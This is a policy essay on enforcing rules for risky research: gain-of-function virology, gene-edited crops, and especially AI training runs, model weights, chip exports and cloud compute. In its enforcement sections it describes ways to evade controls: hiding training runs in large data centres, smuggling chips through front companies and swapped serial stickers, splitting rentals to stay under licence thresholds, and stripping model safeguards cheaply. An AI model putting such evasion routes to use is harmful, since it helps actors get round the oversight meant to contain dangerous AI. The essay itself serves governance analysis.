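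Tying rules to federal funding left another gap. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result in mice. NIH asked why nobody had consulted it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. The virus was also not among the 15 agents in the dual-use policy, and the select agent list covered only hybrids of a different kind. The experiment may well have been safe, but no federal reviewer assessed it beforehand.

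Before 2025, federal policies on gain-of-function research did not cover work done without federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Agencies had written the policies as conditions on grants, which they can impose without a new law, so the policies did not bind a company with no federal grants. The select agent rules, which rest on a statute, bind private and public laboratories alike, but only those that hold a listed pathogen or toxin.

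### From a list to a judgement about consequences

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. NIH then told researchers to identify work that might qualify. *Science* magazine reported in July 2025 that the agency had identified more than 40 projects, some on tuberculosis. Researchers whose projects stopped that summer waited about a year to see the new rules.

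The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced all four earlier policies and covers work with almost any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing. A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it both seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund such work at all.

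Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a test of potential consequences. The new test closes the gap for unlisted agents but is much harder to apply. Scientists could look up the 2012 policy's 15 agents in a minute, but they must now estimate whether an experiment could overwhelm hospitals or disrupt trade in a crop. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness agency, calls the old policies "complex and subjective" and the new one "a single, clear standard". The new policy does set a single standard, but scientists could easily disagree about what counts as "significant".

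Each lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess the risks, and an independent body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said did not meet the definition. Funding agencies must also review those statements. If a funded experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to report can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

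Reviewers decide whether the scientist has changed a dangerous experiment enough for it to fall outside the ban, not whether good containment makes it acceptable. Under a footnote, they must also weigh possible medical benefits. Officials can request a faster review in an emergency. Infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. Their concern is reasonable, since some studies of how a virus might resist a drug help doctors choose the next drug. How much useful work stops will depend on how reviewers interpret "significant".

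The policy narrows the funding gap but does not close it. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must now check all its research in the field and report potentially dangerous projects every year, even if a foundation or company pays for them. An experiment like Boston University's would be much harder to miss. But the U.S. Government only encourages institutions without federal funding to do the same, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. It also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new agents by software, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern.

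Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The May 2025 suspension continues until they do and the review system is in place. The earlier written ban has therefore become a pause of at least a year and a half for some researchers, while a private laboratory could lawfully have continued the same work.

### Modified crops: the method or the result?

Genetically modified crops have produced the longest argument over whether to regulate a technique or what it makes. The EU's 2001 law regulates the technique. If a breeder alters a plant's genes in certain ways, the plant counts as a genetically modified organism (GMO), and the breeder needs authorisation to grow or sell it. The law exempts older methods with a long safety record, such as treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

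Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, came later. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that plants from newer mutation techniques did not share the exemption. A breeder therefore needed GMO authorisation for a plant with a single small edit, but not for one produced by using radiation to cause thousands of random mutations and keeping the useful ones, even if both plants had the same useful change.

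This rule was also difficult to enforce. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) accepts that laboratories cannot distinguish some edited plants from conventional ones, because the DNA can be identical. An inspector who tests a grain shipment at a port may find the mutation but not how it got there. The only evidence of its origin is the breeder's records, which may be in another country.

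Canada regulates plants based on their traits. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2009) defines a plant with a novel trait by two conditions, "regardless of method": the trait is new to that species as farmers grow it in Canada, and the plant could seriously harm the environment. This covers risks that the EU's rule misses. However it was bred, a herbicide-tolerant crop can breed with wild relatives or encourage farmers to spray until weeds become resistant. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) reports assessing more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, over 25 of them from conventional breeding.

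Canada's rule also covers plants that other countries would not regulate. An expert quoted in Seed World, a trade magazine, says the regulations can often double the cost of a new variety and add two years to its development. A survey of Canadian breeders in Seed World found that 27 per cent ran field trials abroad to avoid the Canadian requirements. Some aimed for as little novelty as possible to keep their plants outside the rules. A trigger based on novelty can discourage useful improvements as well as risky ones. Breeders have an interest in complaining about regulation, but moving trials abroad costs money, so the burden is probably real. Even so, 32 per cent of those surveyed thought the Canadian system gave them a competitive advantage.

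A trait rule also relies on breeders to recognise a novel trait and tell the agency. If they fail to recognise one, nobody reviews the plant before release. The 2023 guidance made the decision easier by requiring authorisation for every plant that contains foreign DNA and every new commercial herbicide tolerance. The foreign DNA requirement brings back something close to a process rule, since it applies even when the foreign gene does nothing worrying.

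The EU has moved in Canada's direction. Its new regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. It covers edited plants that contain no genes from unrelated species and divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Once authorities have verified this, they will treat the plants like ordinary ones. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GMO rules.

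The boundary is a set of numerical limits. In a small targeted change, a breeder may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have no more than three such changes. A plant may have at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, can have three times as many as barley, which has two. These limits are easy to check against a breeder's file, but they are a weak measure of danger, because deleting one important gene could matter more than making 20 small changes elsewhere.

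| Plant | EU until July 2028 | EU afterwards | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit for disease resistance | GMO authorisation | Conventional, once verified | Authorisation only if novel and potentially harmful |
| The same change from radiation | No GMO authorisation | No GMO authorisation | Authorisation only if novel and potentially harmful |
| New herbicide tolerance from conventional breeding | No GMO authorisation | No GMO authorisation | Authorisation |
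| New herbicide tolerance from editing | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Authorisation |
| Gene from an unrelated species | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Authorisation |

The reform leaves much of the old system in place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate route to approval. Even for plants, the process used still determines whether the law applies, because only breeders who use the new techniques have to ask for verification.

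The compromise is clearest for herbicide tolerance. The EU excluded gene-edited plants with that trait from Category 1 because they can lead to resistant weeds and more spraying. According to the regulation's preamble, this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet from 2028 a farmer will still be able to plant a herbicide-tolerant crop made by chemical mutation that never went through GMO review, while the gene-edited equivalent would need authorisation.

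## Which rules can be enforced, and at what cost?

Rules on very large training runs are the easiest to enforce, because each run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Officials will notice a public release at once, but they can't undo it. Rules against possessing or fine-tuning weights are the hardest to enforce, because a person can do either with equipment that fits in a cupboard.

To enforce any of these rules, officials have to detect a breach, find out who committed it, have legal authority over that person, and have a remedy that still does some good. Failing at any step means the rule isn't enforced, so even if officials succeeded nine times out of ten at each one, and the steps were independent, they would deal with only about two thirds of breaches.

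The table assumes that each activity requires official permission:

| Rule on | Detecting a breach | Identifying who did it | Jurisdiction | A remedy that still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing weights | Unlikely without an informant or a search | Easy once officials find a copy | Holders and hosts at home | Seizure, if no other copies exist |
| Large training runs | Likely if the data centre is undeclared, harder inside a declared one | Easy, from the owner's or tenant's records | Sites at home; abroad, mostly through the supply of chips | Stopping the run before it finishes |
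| Fine-tuning | Possible on a company's service, unlikely on private machines | Depends on whether account details are genuine | Service providers and users at home | Little, since anyone with the original can repeat it |
| Release | Almost certain | Easy unless the publisher is anonymous | Developers at home | None for copies already downloaded |

Stopping a training run is a better remedy than the others, but a developer stopped on day 60 of a 100-day run would still have a partly trained model. Officials would also have to secure the saved copies.

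### What an inspector can see

Some arithmetic shows why training is much easier to detect than fine-tuning. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, costs $2 an hour to rent, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

| | Large training run | Fine-tuning run |
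|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 10^21 |
| Chips and time | 29,000 chips for 100 days | 8 chips for 3.6 days |
| Electrical power | 41 megawatts | 11 kilowatts |
| Rental cost | $139 million | $1,400 |

The large run uses as much power as more than 30,000 American homes. Its site needs a substation, cooling equipment and many lorryloads of servers, so a government would find it hard to miss one on its own territory. The fine-tuning run uses about as much power as a home electric car charger. An inspector who found its eight chips could not tell from the outside whether they were fine-tuning a model or rendering a film.

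A developer can hide even the large run in a big data centre. Some now hold more than 200,000 chips, and the run would use about 15 per cent of them. An inspector could see that the site existed but would need its logs to know what the chips were doing. The developer could also use fewer chips by running 9,600 of them for 300 days, and chips five times as fast would reduce the original 29,000 to 5,800.

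Weights are even harder to detect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can move it in about 13 minutes. The file fits on a wallet-sized drive and looks like random data once encrypted. Running one copy would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which fit in two ordinary AI servers.

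By the same figures, compliance would be a proportionally much smaller expense for the large run than for fine-tuning. A $1 million audit would add less than one per cent to the cost of the large run, while a $5,000 review would cost more than three times as much as the fine-tuning it examined. Some dangerous fine-tuning is far cheaper still, since removing a model's safeguards can cost less than a dollar.

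### Chip sales

The best evidence about evasion comes from chips, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the policy and began to consider some exports to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November it tightened the rules on data centres in other countries.

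Smugglers have moved these chips in large quantities. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions of 14 people who allegedly used respectable-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and false labels. One of the supposed buyers was a property firm that had never completed a deal. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that in the largest case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports a separate case, in which prosecutors accuse a Californian business owner of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

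The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors say these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. A recording allegedly shows a broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines in December, just before a Commerce Department visit. If each missing server held the usual eight chips, the buyer had sent away about 17,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26 run in less than six months.

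Most of this remains unproven. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November, but a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant lives in Taiwan, where American police cannot make arrests. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in a case of their own, reportedly including Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). They allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China.

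Some routes around chip export controls look like ordinary business. A CBS investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some had then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. An export officer who checks only the first sale would see an American company buying chips at a US address.

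Officials have also been slow to act on information available to them. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about a regulation it has to enforce.

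The remedies have been weak too. In May 2026 the department confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence for these chips wherever it is located. But data centres that may have received chips without a licence could keep using them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells (2026). This leniency has a practical reason, since other customers may depend on the same machines. Still, a buyer who got the chips unlawfully could go on training with them.

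Congress may require checks on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers may attach to the annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, statements by companies and location signals. Location signals work by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted computer, which shows roughly where the chip is. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it, and so can't be in Shanghai. The signal doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, which protects the customer's privacy but also limits what officials learn.

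The chip industry's trade association has called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but he has worked with the company on the technical details.

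Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hair dryer supports the point. The version Rehman examined would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the defence package.

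### Cloud companies

A company that can't buy chips can rent them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department did not consider remote use an export, even when the chips were rented. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not lawfully import.

The November rule narrows this gap. It requires a licence when the seller knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip rated at 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips.

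At 40 per cent of their rated speed, as in the earlier example, those 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore applies to customers long before they could train a frontier model at one site. It would not help control fine-tuning, because the same chips could finish the 10^21-operation run in under an hour.

A customer who rented 700 chips from each of four companies could perform 10^25 operations in about 103 days, if the chips worked together efficiently across four sites. The rule addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a whole. But each company sees only its own part of the work and has no obvious way to know what its competitors' customers are doing.

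The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips after buying them. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A large cloud company has lawyers who can trace a customer's ownership through several holding companies, but a small operator in Johor may decide that it is cheaper to refuse anyone with a Chinese investor.

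Customer checks rely on the provider being honest. One threat Ansari considers is a provider that lies about which model it is running. Officials could guard against this by auditing data centres themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a minimally intrusive proposal in which an auditor would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The test would protect privacy because the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, but a chip busy with other work, such as weather forecasting, would also fail.

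### Developers' own security

While a developer keeps the only copies of a model, the developer's security does more to prevent unlawful possession than any law against possession. That security is also fairly easy to regulate, because there are only a few frontier developers and officials know where they are. An inspector can test it by hiring specialists to try to steal a dummy file and seeing whether anyone notices.

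The think tank RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached Level 3. That assessment is more than two years old, and companies have since added protections.

One simple protection is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to leave instead of 13 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They hinder the company's own engineers, who have legitimate reasons to move weights between data centres, and they don't stop someone who can walk out with a drive.

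Insiders are the harder problem, as they were for laboratories that hold anthrax. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres to a personal account over roughly a year. Those files were not model weights, but employees could use the same method to copy anything they can open. Stricter vetting and monitoring would help, but would intrude on staff privacy and burden companies that recruit many of their researchers abroad. None of these measures stops customers from distilling a model through its paid service.

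### Hosting sites

Most people who download open-weight models get them from a handful of websites. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. A court can order a site like this to remove a file, and removal stops casual users, who won't search for another copy.

A site can recognise an exact copy of a forbidden model by computing a digital fingerprint of the file. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so even slight fine-tuning will get the model past the check. Comparing the weights is more reliable, but it takes more computing and fails for distilled models. Human review is unrealistic. If officials spent ten minutes on each of two million models, the work would occupy about 185 people for a year, and they would learn little from most of the descriptions developers post.

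People can also avoid the big hosting sites. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network, where no company controls the copies. Meta's requests to hosting sites did not stop the weights from spreading.

Making hosts legally liable for dangerous models would give them a reason to look harder for them, but also to delete anything doubtful, including models that researchers use to study safeguards. A sensible duty would be narrower. It could require large hosts to act quickly when a regulator identifies a particular file, keep records of who uploaded it, and look for close copies. That would slow the spread of a dangerous model by days or weeks, which would help if defenders use the time to repair their software.

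### Hardware that locks weights

Some researchers want chips to enforce the rules. Under one design, the developer encrypts a model's weights and keeps the key. When a customer wants to run the model, a secure part of the chip proves which hardware and software it is using. The developer's computer then sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in protected memory. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run the model without the key.

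Parts of this technology already exist. Nvidia sells chips that can keep data encrypted while they process it, and cloud companies rent them to banks and hospitals. But those products protect a willing customer's secrets from outsiders. A chip meant to enforce the law must also resist tampering by its owner, who may have years to take it apart.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes other possible locks. A chip could stop working after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. Its fast connections could also be limited to a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a cluster big enough for frontier training. The paper proposes these controls to make a worldwide pause in dangerous training possible, but it acknowledges that the hardware changes are not ready.

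A lock would not cover chips already in use, so a developer could avoid it by buying older machines, which would remain useful for years. It would also not restrict weights that a developer has published without encryption. A developer could publish encrypted weights that run only on approved chips, but then outsiders could not freely study or alter the model, and letting them do so is most of the reason for publishing it.

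Foreign buyers have good reason to dislike the idea. Whoever issues the licences could switch off a hospital's servers during a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing keys might do the same. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of its chips, which the company denied. Gomes, who favours controls in hardware, thinks they would need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Without one, the controls would give the countries that design chips new power over other countries.

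### Chemicals, pathogens and weights

Inspectors of chemical plants and pathogen laboratories have physical advantages that inspectors of AI models lack. The table adds chips, since many people who accept this difference would control them instead:

| | Toxic chemicals | Pathogens | Model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Every batch needs materials and equipment | Low for a skilled person with a live sample | Almost nothing | Very high; only a few factories can make them |
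| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, it can multiply | No | No, though chips wear out |
| Detectability | Plants, ingredients and residues leave traces | Samples are easy to hide; outbreaks are not | A file is easy to hide | Large clusters are visible, single servers are not |
| Scarce inputs | Some ingredients | Samples and skill, less so as DNA synthesis improves | None for copying; chips for running | Specialised machines and factories |
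| Closeness of variants | Chemists must make and test each one | Mutations arise naturally | Anyone can make thousands cheaply | New designs take years |
| Can anyone recall it? | Stocks, yes; a cloud of gas, no | Stored samples, yes; an epidemic, no | Not once copies spread | Yes, if officials can find them |

The biggest difference is how well an inventory can show that something has been taken. If a factory buys ten tonnes of an ingredient and uses eight, an inspector can ask about the other two without suspecting anyone in particular. A laboratory can count its vials, though a thief could take a trace and grow more. Copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory of weights can't reveal that a copy was taken, and an inspector has to check access records and network traffic instead.

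Inspectors could confirm that states had destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, but they can't confirm that a developer has destroyed a model's weights. Even if they watch the developer delete the weights, another copy may exist.

Variants are a problem in all three fields, but they appear faster in some than in others. A chemist avoiding a drug law has to design a new molecule, make it and find out what it does, while someone avoiding a list of forbidden model files can produce a new version in minutes and test it the same afternoon. A list of files would therefore need a definition of "derived from" as soon as it took effect, whereas drug law worked for years before it needed one.

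Several lessons carry over, mostly those about places and people. Many inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty visit plants that make no listed chemical but could be converted to do so. AI inspectors could likewise visit any data centre above a certain size, whatever its owner said it was for. Pathogen laboratories have learned to check staff repeatedly and to prove that a method of killing anthrax works before treating the spores as dead. A developer could similarly be required to prove that its safeguards hold, or that its test environment is cut off from the internet. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 suggest that such proof would be useful.

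Screening DNA orders is the closest precedent for checking cloud customers. Both checks happen at the point of sale, cause most buyers no trouble, and depend on every supplier taking part. Both also become less effective once customers can do the work on their own equipment.

### Would it be better to control chips?

Advocates of chip controls argue that the right counterpart to enriched uranium is chips rather than weights. They liken weights to the knowledge of how a nuclear bomb works, which nobody tries to control in the way they control uranium. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive items that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies.

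Belfield proposes basing a treaty on this. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. Each chip would have an identity number and a register entry, and inspectors would make random checks that chips were in their registered locations. A country that refused would struggle to build the next frontier model, though it would not face sanctions for holding a model file.

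This is the best answer to the enforcement problem, and the figures above support it for large training runs. But the analogy is imperfect, because uranium has few peaceful uses outside power stations and reactors, while the same chips can train a frontier model, design a drug or recommend films. An inspector can also measure how far uranium has been enriched, but can't tell by looking at a chip whether it has spent six months on a forbidden training run.

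The more serious objection is that the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, an ability that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 3,600 after three years and 900 after five, even without better chips. Distillation can reduce the number even faster. A developer that trained a student model with 8 × 10^24 operations would need about 2,300 chips for 100 days, a twelfth of the original number. Reuters has reported that China is expanding its use of distillation to get around the chip rules, according to Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

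Belfield accepts that the plan assumes the computing used for the largest models will keep growing, and that big gains in efficiency or in training across scattered sites would weaken it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the legal threshold whenever a model reached a given standard with less computing. That keeps the rule accurate but makes it harder to enforce, because each reduction brings in smaller clusters with more owners, eventually including clusters of the size a university or an insurer might run.

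Efficiency gains help the leading developers too, so the most capable models may still need enormous clusters. Governments could then still use chip controls to learn who was about to train one, even after the controls had stopped keeping last year's abilities from everyone else. The controls would also limit how widely someone could use a stolen or distilled model. A gang with 13 chips could run one copy of the trillion-parameter model, while 29,000 chips could run about 2,200 copies at once. For attacks that depend on running many copies, such as searching thousands of networks for flaws, that difference would matter long after the weights had spread.
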